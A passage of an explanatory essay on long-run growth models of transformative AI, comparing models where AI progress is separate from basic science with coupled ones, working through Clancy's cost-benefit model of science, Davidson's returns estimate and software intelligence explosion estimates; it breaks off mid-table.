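# Transformative AI as a separate research sphere or one coupled to basic science in long-run growth models

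## The modelling choice and the equations behind it

Long-run growth models are sets of equations for how an economy's output rises over decades as people build machines and discover ideas. Economists now use them to study transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Anyone building such a model has to decide what AI progress depends on. In some models it depends only on the AI sphere, meaning the people, computers, money and knowledge that produce better AI systems. In others it also depends on the rest of science, which AI may speed up in turn. The rest of science includes basic science, which is research aimed at understanding rather than at a product, done mostly in universities and public institutes. Few growth models give basic science its own variable. Most have a single stock called "research", "ideas" or productivity,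 and a result about that stock does not necessarily hold for basic science.

Suppose a foundation finds a way to make science faster, perhaps by picking better grants. Does transformative AI then arrive sooner, and does the answer change a forecast of economic growth? If AI needs nothing from the rest of science, its arrival date stays the same, and the foundation can add up the benefits of faster science without considering AI timing. If faster science brings AI forward, the foundation's work leads to earlier AI as well as better medicine, and whether that is good overall may depend on what AI does. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, Clancy, an innovation economist whose cost-benefit report on science leaves AI outside the model, says that people in his field more or less take the goodness of science as given, and that this now looks like a mistake.

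### Four links

Four links do most of the work in these models:

- Science to AI. A result in statistics or physics makes AI research more productive, or gives chip designers a better material.
- AI to science. AI systems do part of the work of researchers in other fields, as they already do in predicting how proteins fold.
- Output to AI. A richer economy buys more chips and power stations and hires more AI researchers.
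- AI to output. AI does work in offices and factories, and output rises.

Nearly every growth model also links science to output. This gives science a second, less direct effect on AI, because discoveries make the economy richer and a richer economy buys more chips.

Through a knowledge link, a discovery in one field directly raises the productivity of research in another. Through a money link, progress in one field raises output, and the extra output pays for research or computers in another. A money link can connect fields that share no ideas. For example, a vaccine that keeps people at work increases what an economy can spend on data centres.

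If AI is modelled as a separate sphere, its progress does not depend on progress in the rest of science. One-way coupling means that science speeds up AI or AI speeds up science, but not both. Under two-way coupling, each speeds up the other, creating a feedback loop. The first two labels overlap when AI speeds up science but science does not speed up AI, because the coupling is one-way and the AI sphere is still separate. In such a model, the foundation cannot change when transformative AI arrives, even if AI's effect on science dominates the growth forecast.

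A numerical example shows why the missing return arrow matters so much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw each link as an arrow and give it an elasticity: the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, so there is no loop if any of them is zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% more AI technology eventually yields 0.4% more scientific knowledge, and that 1% more scientific knowledge eventually yields 0.5% more AI technology. An initial 1% increase in AI technology then leads to a further increase of 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. If either arrow were missing, the total would be 1%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add up knowledge loops and money loops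 across many sectors and find that growth explodes when their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns.

Evidence from economic history suggests that coupling between theory and practice can emerge over time. The historian Joel Mokyr argued that modern growth began when theoretical and applied knowledge started to reinforce each other in the eighteenth century, so that "growth in one increases the marginal product of the other". Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested this on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. A language model scored how innovative each title was and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge. Early in the seventeenth century, titles that drew more on the other kind were no more innovative than others in their field and year, or less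 so, but the relationship turned positive around 1740. The theoretical category is broader than basic science (it includes encyclopedias), and the core result is an association between texts, so it cannot supply an elasticity for a growth model. However, it is evidence against assuming that coupling stays constant over time.

### How a stock of ideas grows

Most of the models share one equation. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced it to repair a prediction of the growth models of the time. In those models the growth rate was proportional to the amount of research, so twice as many researchers meant twice the growth rate. As Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out, a growing population should then have produced ever faster growth in income per person, and twentieth-century data contradict that. The repaired equation, now called the semi-endogenous ideas production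 function, is

dA/dt = v R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount researchers add to it per year. R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The constant v is the productivity of research, which a better way of picking grants would raise. The exponent λ (parallelization) measures how much faster progress gets when more research goes on at once. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the ideas added per year, while at lower values the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (diminishing returns) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the field advances, with a larger β meaning a faster increase in difficulty.

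In Jones's model, A applies to the whole economy. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. R includes both a university mathematician and an engineer at a carmaker, and the model does not separate basic science from other research.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = v R^λ A^(−β)

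Now look for balanced growth, a path on which every quantity grows at a constant rate. If research input grows at the rate n, the factor R^λ rises at λn a year. The factor A^(−β) shrinks at βg a year. The growth rate g stays constant only if the two cancel, so βg = λn, or

g = (λ/β) n = r n

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research: the percentage gain in a technology, in the long run, from 1% more research input. With r = 0.33 and research input growing at 4% a year, the technology grows at 1.3% a year. If it starts out growing at a different rate, it gradually returns to this one. When it grows faster than 1.3%, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research input, so growth slows. With λ = 1, half of any small gap in the growth rate closes in about 17 years.

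The value 0.33 is close to estimates from US data. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β for the whole US economy at about 3 if λ is 1. The values for single technologies can be very different. The density of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year for decades while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, from which Jones gets a β of about 0.2, making r about 5.

Suppose the foundation's spending permanently raises v by 10%, with λ = 1. Growth immediately jumps from 1.3% to about 1.45%, then gradually returns to 1.3%, leaving the stock of ideas about 3% larger than it would have been. Jones drew the general conclusion in the 1998 paper that research subsidies may raise the level of income but do not raise its long-run growth rate. A 10% gain in research productivity has the same effect as 2.4 years of growth in research input, so once the adjustment is over,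 the economy reaches every later level of technology about 2.4 years early. If transformative AI is one of those levels, it also comes early, though by less than 2.4 years if it is due before the adjustment is complete. If AI has its own stock of ideas that the general stock does not affect, its arrival date does not change.

A change in the date transformative AI arrives can affect a growth forecast more than the 3% does. If an economy grows at 2% a year before transformative AI and, for illustration, at 10% afterwards, then having it arrive one year earlier makes output about 8% higher in every later year.

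### When growth explodes

So far people have supplied the research input from outside the equation. Self-improvement means that the technology supplies its own research input, and the simplest way to write that is

dy/dt = y^(1−β)

Here y is the level of the technology and β now stands for diminishing returns net of whatever the technology contributes to its own research. The growth rate is y^(−β). When β is above zero, growth slows as y rises. At exactly zero the growth rate is constant and y follows an ordinary exponential. Below zero every advance raises the growth rate, and the solution reaches infinity in finite time. That last case is explosive growth in the strict sense. The doubling times make the difference plain. They are in years, for a technology that starts at y = 1 with a growth rate of 100% a year:

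| Net β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | infinite after 2 years |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | steady exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | ever slower |

Jones's estimates of β are all positive, so something has to push the net value below zero. In the AI models the push comes from software that does research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C a fixed stock of computers. The number of AI researchers those computers can run is then proportional to A times C. Put A × C in place of R, and the equation becomes

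dA/dt = v C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Net diminishing returns are now β − λ, which is negative when λ is greater than β, that is, when r exceeds 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) derives this condition from the ideas production function for AI software alone, setting aside limits from computers and data. Its model is a pure separate-sphere model, with no term for science or the economy.

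Efficiency is convenient to measure but may not be the right thing to measure. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the computing needed to train a model to a given level, and they note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes Jones's equation as the standard tool for modelling AI progress, but objects that it does not distinguish between doing the same research with fewer resources and doing research that was previously out of reach.

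*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses "explosive" more loosely, to mean world output growing by more than 30% a year, which is a high but finite rate. An economy can meet this definition without meeting the strict one, and an economy on a strictly explosive path can still be growing at 3%. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) adds that growth can outpace every exponential without ever reaching infinity. If dy/dt equals y times the logarithm of y, for example, the result is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Each round of the feedback loop also takes time, because the next system has to be built and trained. If that generation time stays fixed, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvement per generation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The sign of the net β matters for a forecast because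 it determines whether the next doubling is quicker or slower than the last, for as long as the equation holds.

### Machines in place of people

Software that does research is a special case of task automation. Economists divide the work of a sector into tasks and define the automation share, f, as the fraction that AI does instead of people. Automation changes how the input grows, because in a modern economy higher output leads people to invest in more machines but does not produce more workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses this contrast to define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Before industrialization, labour behaved more like capital does now, because better harvests fed more people, and the same kind of equation fits the slow acceleration of population over the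 past million years.

Automation therefore adds a link from money to research, but this need not lead to explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek model an economy where machines take over research while production still needs people. Research input now grows with output, and at r = 1/3 the long-run growth rate rises from one third of population growth to one half of it. Automating production has a far larger effect, because machines then make more machines. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organization Forethought gives rough odds that each of three loops is enough by itself to sustain acceleration: about 50% for better AI software, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for the production of more chips. These odds are judgements, not measurements, but they rise as the loop moves from software into the physical economy.

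Bottlenecks have the opposite effect. A bottleneck is a task that others cannot replace, so doing more of everything else does little good. If a sector's tasks must all advance in step and machines take over nine tenths of them, the workers can move to the remaining tenth, putting ten times as many on each task. Output can then rise at most tenfold, however many machines are added. The limit is higher if abundant work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, Trammell and Korinek's formula allows a hundredfold rise from the same degree of automation. The limit therefore depends heavily on how replaceable the last tasks are, which nobody can observe until automation gets that far. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues list five possible bottlenecks: human judgement, data, and computing for experiments, for training and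 for running the AI researchers.

### What independence requires

AI progress is fully independent of what happens elsewhere only if AI research uses no knowledge from other fields, its funding does not depend on the rest of the economy, and it does not compete with other fields for researchers.

A modeller can impose the knowledge condition by leaving other fields out of the equation, but the value of r comes from historical data and so still carries those fields' past effects. Trammell and Korinek make this explicit. The r of about 5 for semiconductors holds only if chip research gained nothing from other industries, and the estimates above 1 for AI software come before any allowance for such spillovers. If outside science in fact supplied half of the progress in chips, chip research itself had an r of 2.5. The outside share would have to be four fifths for r to fall to 1, which seems high.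 For software, a much smaller share could be enough. If the measured r is 1.2, an outside share of one sixth lowers it to 1, and a model that predicted an explosion no longer does.

AI funding is hard to isolate. Even an AI company that buys computers with its own revenue relies on customers whose incomes depend on the rest of the economy. Strictly, only a budget that follows a preset path is isolated. Treating AI funding as isolated can still be a good approximation over a short period, because AI can take a larger share of spending even if total spending doesn't grow. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information processing equipment in 2024 at less than 2% of GDP. While the share is that small, a change of a few per cent in GDP hardly affects what AI companies can buy. Once the share is large, AI investment can't grow much faster than the economy.

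Competition for researchers is a negative link between science and AI. If the foundation's programme draws physicists out of AI companies, it speeds up science but delays AI. With r = 1, a permanent 2% loss of research input leaves AI technology about 2% below its old path in the long run. AI companies can also slow science by hiring from universities. Automation shifts the competition from researchers to computers, since a chip running an AI programmer can't run an AI biologist at the same time.

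A need for data can prevent independence even where all three conditions hold. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further AI progress may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as records of what people learn on the job. The growth of output would then limit the pace of AI research, regardless of its budget or number of virtual researchers.

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips needs no money from the wider economy, but its r may depend on decades of physics and mathematics done outside AI research. A model in which AI advances only through investment in chips has no knowledge link. But the foundation can still make transformative AI arrive sooner in that model, because faster science raises output and part of that output buys chips.

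## A cost-benefit model of science that leaves AI outside

Clancy (2024) wrote *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* for Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, to answer its question of whether faster science does more good than harm. He ran the funder's programme of grants to improve scientific institutions. In his model, science cannot make transformative AI arrive sooner. AI matters mainly because its arrival would end the period in which past trends are useful for forecasting.

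The "science" in this model is close to basic science, and Clancy puts its cost at about $357 billion, the amount the world spent on basic research in 2019.

### What a year of science is worth

The model compares the status quo, in which science continues, with a world in which all science stops for one year and then resumes. The difference in total human welfare between them is the value of a year of science. Clancy also uses this difference to estimate the benefit of an extra year's worth of science if better institutions sped it up.

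The one-year pause in science changes nobody's income or health until year 74, because science takes about 20 years to turn into technology in rich countries and the technology takes about 54 more to reach the average person in the world. For that one year, income growth from technology drops from 1% to 0.75%, which leaves everyone 0.25% poorer from then on than they would have been. Medicine is also set back by about seven months.

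Clancy's estimate that a pause in science would eliminate a quarter of growth is a judgement call. About 26% of US patents in 2018 cited a scientific article directly, and about 61% of US patents from 1975 to 2015 had at least an indirect link to one. Clancy assumes that inventors would keep working with older science during the pause and lose only part of the progress that depends on science. He thinks a permanent stop would do far more damage.

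He weighs these benefits against the danger that science may at some point, perhaps around 2038, let small groups engineer pandemics far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the period after that the "time of perils", and everyone alive in it faces an extra annual chance d of dying. A one-year pause delays its start by a year. Only biological dangers count towards d, so it excludes risks from AI itself.

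In a rough version of the trade-off, a parent cares about a child, born as the perils begin, and a grandchild, the first to benefit from the extra science. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so one more year of exposure means an expected loss of 2d lifetimes. The extra science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The loss and the benefits balance when 2d = 0.386%, or d ≈ 0.19% a year. The full models give a slightly lower break-even value.

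### Where transformative AI comes in

Trends in income and health can't be trusted forever, and Clancy handles this with what he calls epistemic regimes. Within a regime, the past is a good guide to the future. Each year there is a probability p that the current regime continues and a probability 1 − p that it ends, whether through transformative AI, nuclear war or something nobody has thought of. Expected welfare is then

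V = Σ { p^t n(t) u(t) + (1 − p^t) n̂(t) û(t) }

Here n(t) is the number of people alive in year t, and u(t) is each person's welfare that year. A healthy year at today's income counts as 2 units, and welfare rises with the logarithm of income. Hats mark the same quantities after the regime has ended.

Clancy then assumes that a pause in science changes neither p nor anything that happens in the new regime. The second half of the formula is therefore the same with or without the pause, and it cancels when he subtracts one world from the other. This means he doesn't have to estimate the value of life after transformative AI. AI affects the comparison only through the factor p^t, which works like a discount rate.

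He sets p at 0.98. The 2% annual chance of leaving is the sum, rounded up, of 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.08% for extinction from other causes and 0.3% for a major economic break. The AI figure comes from a panel at Open Philanthropy whose members put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. That range is equivalent to 0.5% to 2.9% a year, and 1.6% a year is equivalent to 27.5% by 2043. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he agreed that a break every 50 years is more often than history suggests, but defended the figure by saying that the near future is likely to be stranger than the recent past.

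Elsewhere in the model, Clancy takes his pandemic risks from a 2022 forecasting tournament, and to interpret the answers he has to estimate how likely the forecasters thought transformative AI was. As a proxy, he uses their forecasts of whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2100. The superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, put the chance at 2.75%, and AI experts put it at 25%. The 1.6% annual chance he uses to discount the future is much higher, adding up to about 71% over the same period. He chooses the higher rate deliberately, because discounting the distant future more heavily strengthens the case for a pause, and he wants to test whether the case for science still holds.

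### Why leave AI out?

Clancy, who calls AI "a different bucket" in the 80,000 Hours interview, gives only brief reasons for leaving it out. In a footnote, he writes that major labs outside traditional academia currently drive the rate of progress in AI, whereas fundamental advances in the life sciences still come mostly from within it. Later, while discussing whether the dangerous biology might already be in print, he adds that basic science does not constrain further progress in AI, "as arguably seems to be the case at the present moment".

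He offers these remarks to explain why a report on science policy should concentrate on biology, and they may be enough for that. They are weak support for a zero in an equation, because they concern where AI research happens, and a company lab can still depend on results from universities, on people trained there or on instruments that physicists developed. How much company labs depend on these is an empirical question.

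In an example from the same interview, though, AI gained from progress elsewhere in ways no planner would have predicted. Video games created a market for cheap chips that do many calculations in parallel, and people put huge amounts of text on the web for reasons unrelated to AI. Together these supplied the ingredients for large language models and, he thinks, probably hastened them. Neither is basic science, so the example doesn't contradict his footnote.

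The mathematician John von Neumann made a more general version of this point in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?". Clancy quotes him as arguing that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that holding back one technology would require stopping all technological progress. Von Neumann thought attempts to separate useful subjects from harmful ones would probably fail within a decade. Clancy replies that if transformative AI is near, even a few years of separation could be valuable. But if von Neumann was right that technologies and sciences are intertwined, the same should be true of AI, and a separation that lasts less than ten years is too short for a model that runs for centuries.

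The assumption that AI develops independently of science also affects the result. Near the start of his report, Clancy describes the outcome he fears most. AI develops in parallel with academic science and would eventually have supplied a defence against engineered viruses, but a successful science programme makes the viruses arrive sooner without speeding up the defence, which creates the extra year of danger.

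AI does affect the biological danger in his account, so the AI sphere has some influence outside itself. In an appendix, he assumes that large organisations get new capabilities immediately and small groups get them after a lag, which gives defenders a lead. If capabilities grow by 3% a year and the lag is 20 years (both figures are illustrative), defenders have 1.8 times attackers' capabilities, assuming science produces equal numbers of defensive and offensive ones. If AI gives small groups immediate access to half of what they would otherwise wait for, the ratio falls to 1.3, and with access to everything it falls to 1. Faster science widens the lead as long as some lag remains.

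### The results without extinction

Clancy expresses returns as multiples of the welfare gained by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He runs two versions of the model. In the simpler one, a pause slows population growth permanently, so small differences in health compound for centuries. In the version he prefers, the number of births is fixed and medical progress gradually leaves less and less to cure.

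| Extra annual risk of death in the time of perils | Return, simpler health model | Return, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (biosecurity experts) | 239 | 48 |

His headline figure is about 70. He calculated the risks by converting median forecasts from the tournament into annual death rates. The two groups were still 18-fold apart after arguing with each other at length. The experts' figure is equivalent to one additional pandemic every two and a half years, each as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021.

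Even so, the experts' estimate is well below the extra risk at which science would do more harm than good. The return to science reaches zero at an extra risk of 0.15% a year in the simpler model and 0.13% in the preferred one, over three times the experts' estimate. Whether the perils begin next year or in 15 years makes little difference.

If science can no longer delay the perils, its return is positive however large the risk. AI is the most likely reason this would happen, because the necessary biology may already be published and people may only need AI systems to help them use it. In this case, the simpler model gives a return of 305 with the experts' figures.

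### Extinction

A pandemic that killed everyone would also end progress towards transformative AI, so here Clancy has to drop the assumption that science leaves the next regime alone. It is the only route by which science affects AI in the model, and it can only prevent AI from arriving. Let dx be the annual chance of extinction during the time of perils and E[V*] the expected value of everything that happens after the current regime ends. The value of a year of science becomes

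V_SQ − V_PS − dx · [(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − dx))] · E[V*]

V_SQ and V_PS are welfare within the current regime with science and with the pause. The last term is the price of one more year of exposure: the chance of dying out in that year, times the chance of otherwise reaching the next regime, times what that regime is worth. (The derivation gives a further factor p that the published equation omits, a difference of 2%.)

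Nobody knows E[V*], so Clancy works out how large it must be for science to break even. His unit is W, one year of welfare for everyone alive today. Write E[V*] = mW. A pause is better than science whenever m is larger than these values:

| Annual extinction risk in the time of perils | Break-even m, simpler health model | Break-even m, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00016% (superforecasters) | 90,964 | 18,967 |
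| 0.02286% (biosecurity experts) | 472 | 95 |

Anyone who accepts the experts' estimates and expects humanity to have more than a few good centuries ahead should therefore favor the pause. Under the superforecasters' estimates, the pause is justified only if the future is worth tens of thousands of present-day years.

Clancy sides with faster science. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right and, if they are, a 50% chance that science can still affect the danger. He then gives a 50% chance that faster science couldn't shorten the danger by finding countermeasures. Multiplying these gives about 6%, his estimate of the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. The calculation doesn't include the chance that faster science makes AI arrive sooner. He doesn't calculate an overall expected value, because he distrusts extrapolating so far from experience. Instead, he recommends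 pursuing faster science and lower risks as separate goals.

### The date of AI matters even if science can't move it

Leaving AI outside the model removes the effect of science on AI, but p still captures how AI's timing affects the value of science, and this effect is very large. The benefits of science start in year 74, when on Clancy's figures there is only a 22% chance that the current regime is still in place. That chance would be 10% if the annual chance of leaving the regime were 3%, and 2% if it were 5%.

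Clancy doesn't report returns at those rates, but his equation for the simpler health model gives them. With everything else at his values:

| Annual chance of leaving the regime | Return with no time of perils | Return at the experts' risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 331 | 239 |
| 3% | 54 | 21 |
| 5% | 4 | −7 |

The last entry is negative because the perils begin in year 15, long before the benefits, so an early end to the regime removes more of the benefits than of the harm. This result does not require any extinction risk. The preferred model is much less sensitive to the far future, but it has the same lag. Its income benefit is 39 times the benchmark at a 2% chance. If population is roughly constant, that would fall to about 12 times at 3% and 1.5 times at 5%.

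The 74-year lag is a world average, and people in rich countries would lose less because technology reaches them sooner. If AI comes soon, almost all the effects of science done today would fall in a period for which the model assumes that this science makes no difference, so these figures don't show that it would be worthless. That assumption is hard to believe if AI systems build on the science they inherit.

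### Letting science move the date

Now relax the assumption that matters most for the foundation. The calculation in this part extends Clancy's equations and is not in his report.

Suppose a year of science raises the chance of transformative AI in one particular year by δ. With probability δ, the world enters the new regime at once instead of carrying on in the old one. Entering it is worth E[V*]. Carrying on is worth V_SQ, the welfare that the old regime still has to offer, plus the chance of reaching the new regime later. That chance is (1 − p)/(1 − p + p·dx), slightly below 1 because extinction may come first. Subtracting, the change in value is

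δ × { [p·dx / (1 − p + p·dx)] · E[V*] − V_SQ }

The fraction in square brackets is the probability that extinction comes before the new regime, which is 0.008% on the superforecasters' figures and 1.1% on the experts'. Unless the new regime is worth a vast amount, the first term is small and V_SQ dominates.

Clancy puts V_SQ at about 94W in the simpler health model. His break-even values of m imply that a year of science is worth 0.146W with the superforecasters' risks and 0.107W with the experts'. A second calculation gives the same numbers, since a return of 326 times the benchmark on $357 billion is 2.33 billion units of welfare, and W is 16 billion. A δ of roughly 0.11 to 0.16 percentage points (0.107/94 to 0.146/94) would therefore cancel the whole benefit.

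That would lift one year's chance of transformative AI only from 1.6% to a little over 1.7%. With a 2% annual chance of leaving, the current regime is expected to last another 50 years, and a δ of this size brings its expected end forward by only three or four weeks. If the effect on AI comes 20 years after the science, the usual lag from science to technology, the range is 0.14 to 0.19 points, which hardly changes the conclusion.

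The margin is even smaller in Clancy's preferred model, where a year of science is worth only 0.021W to 0.030W. He gives no V_SQ for that version, but its population lies between today's 8 billion and an eventual 13 billion, which puts V_SQ between about 62W and 101W. The critical δ is then 0.02 to 0.05 points, equivalent to AI arriving four to nine days earlier.

So the cost-benefit result stays the same only if a year without science would delay AI by much less than a month, which is a stricter condition than AI being roughly independent of academic science.

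The calculation counts earlier AI as a cost because it uses Clancy's assumption that the new regime is worth the same whenever it begins. Under that assumption, an earlier start only cuts the old regime short. The assumption seems wrong for many of the futures people have in mind. If AI cures diseases or makes everyone rich, getting it a year earlier means an extra year of the benefits.

Suppose instead that the new regime yields a constant amount of welfare each year until some distant fixed date, and ignore extinction. Arriving now rather than after the expected 50 years adds 50 years of the new regime and gives up the 94W of the old. This is a net gain if the new regime is worth more than 94/50, or about 1.9W, a year. At 10W a year, which could come from a larger population as well as a richer one, a δ of 0.1 points would add about 0.4W. This is roughly three to four times the value the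 simpler model assigns to all the other effects of a year of science. If the new regime is likely to be a disaster, the same δ causes a large expected loss of welfare. Either way, the AI term can easily be bigger than the income and health benefits the model was built to measure.

Coupling also changes the extinction result. In Clancy's model, a year of science adds a year of exposure because it brings the perils forward while AI stays on schedule. If that year of science also raises one year's chance of AI by δ = 2 percentage points, the expected end of the regime moves forward by a year too. The extra exposure is then zero, and so is the extinction term once the missing factor p is restored. With a δ of 1 point, half the term remains. The break-even values of 95 and 472 therefore depend on treating AI as a separate sphere at least as much as on the experts' pessimism about pandemics.

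When E[V*] is very large, the first term in the δ formula exceeds V_SQ even on Clancy's assumption about timing, because earlier AI leaves fewer years in which humanity could die out. This happens when m is above about 8,500 on the experts' figures and about 1.2 million on the superforecasters'. A foundation with that view of the future would care mostly about whether its grants change the timing of AI more than the timing of the perils.

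### A funder that considered the link

Open Philanthropy had already met this problem in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson, 2022), which estimated the return to all research and development, with no separate term for basic science. Davidson used the semi-endogenous ideas production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and a discount rate of only 0.2% a year. The estimated return was 45 times the same benchmark, compared with a funding bar of about 1,000 times. In the shorter *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson, 2022), he thought this estimate could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, before allowing for the model's larger limitations.

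His main estimate leaves out transformative AI. But he also asks what would happen if some future technology, such as AI systems that do independent research, let productivity keep growing without more and more human researchers. The answer depends on whether research today affects when that technology arrives. If it doesn't, research today is worth less than in the main estimate, because the later surge in research would use up the easier ideas anyway, and an extra discovery now would make less difference to what people know afterwards. Clancy's model also gives science a lower value when AI is coming, but through the discount rate.

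If research does bring the technology forward, the returns go up. In a rough calculation, Davidson supposes that beyond some threshold of technology a constant population can sustain 1% productivity growth indefinitely. Spending an extra 1% of GDP on research for a year brings the threshold half a year closer and makes income 0.5% higher at every later date. If the threshold is close, counting the benefits over 100 years gives a return of 50 times ordinary consumption, compared with 22 when growth stagnates. Over 500 years the figures are 250 and 38. If the threshold is 50 years off, the gain is smaller, partly because more research will be under way by then, so half a year's progress at today's pace will save less time. If the technology brings much faster growth, the gain could be far larger, and Davidson mentions increases of well over a hundredfold.

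This didn't settle the funding choice. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team took such technologies seriously but thought that reducing their risks was a better use of money than hastening them, and Davidson agreed. The global health team, for which he made the estimate, was reluctant to let its priorities depend on a possibility that few outsiders accepted. He also thought it fair to leave out the extreme benefits because he had left out the extreme harms. He therefore gave no weight in the estimate to the possibility that research speeds up AI.

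Clancy and Davidson disagree about whether earlier AI is better mainly because they value time differently. In Davidson's rough calculation, earlier AI brings a better future sooner and the gain lasts, so earlier is better before he considers the risks. Clancy assumes the next regime has a fixed value, so earlier arrival only shortens the present one. Neither estimates how far research moves the arrival date. Clancy sets the effect to zero based on who employs AI researchers. Davidson's calculation uses a single level of technology for the whole economy, which makes the effect large by construction.

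## Models in which AI software improves itself while all else is fixed

Clancy's model gives transformative AI an annual chance of arriving but doesn't explain how it would arrive. In software-only models, AI systems do AI research on a fixed stock of computers, and the better software they produce does more research on the same computers. These models assume that nobody adds money or ideas from other fields. If progress keeps accelerating under these conditions, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

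Alan Chan and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, isolate software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Treating AI software as a closed sphere could therefore be a reasonable approximation over a year or two, even if it is a poor one over a decade.

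### Full automation

Their version of the ideas production function is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. E is effective research labour, which includes both people and the AI systems that do their work.

With full automation, E = kA, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), as derived earlier. A 1% improvement in software adds 1% to the research workforce, which raises the growth rate by λ%. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate by β%. Progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, that is, when r exceeds 1.

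The equation E = kA is less certain to hold if the improvement is in training, where the same chips produce a smarter model instead of more copies. E then grows in proportion to A only if the smarter model is equivalent to proportionally more researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable, and it could fail in either direction. They point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case smarter models would add more than the equation implies.

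Their worked example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which makes it roughly 370 times better. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. The 8.5 doublings take about 17 months in total, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the equation, software becomes infinite about two months later.

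The example's estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The data are too limited to estimate either exponent precisely, but Ho and Whitfill hope the ratio r is still reasonably sound. But r only determines whether progress accelerates, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents. If r stays at 1.40/1.01 but λ is 1, the tenfold rise takes 23 months instead of 17, and if λ is 0.5, it takes 44 months.

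Starting from today's pace also leaves out any jump when research is automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that one researcher's daily work would take about 500,000 tokens. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies now employ.

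### Estimating the returns to research

When software and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input, but both rates are difficult to measure.

The earlier work is *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Forethought lists its estimates as about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image classifiers and 3.5 for problem solvers. Chess has unusually good data because engine ratings record progress year by year. For most AI software, researchers have only an average growth rate over the whole period.

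Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research input. All three central estimates are above 1, but the 90% interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Another estimate uses OpenAI data for 2022 to 2025, because papers contain little information about the people training models inside companies. Growth rates here are in log points, where 0.69 a year means doubling every year. Computing grew at about 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. OpenAI's budget suggests that computing makes up about two thirds of research input, so total input grew at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, which is just below the threshold of 1 rather than above it.

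Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from the computer vision figure, raises it because efficiency leaves out new capabilities, lowers it because experiments are scarce, and estimates r at 1.2. The newest estimate, by Karthik Tadepalli in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a given stock of chips. This efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, so r is barely above 1.

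| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
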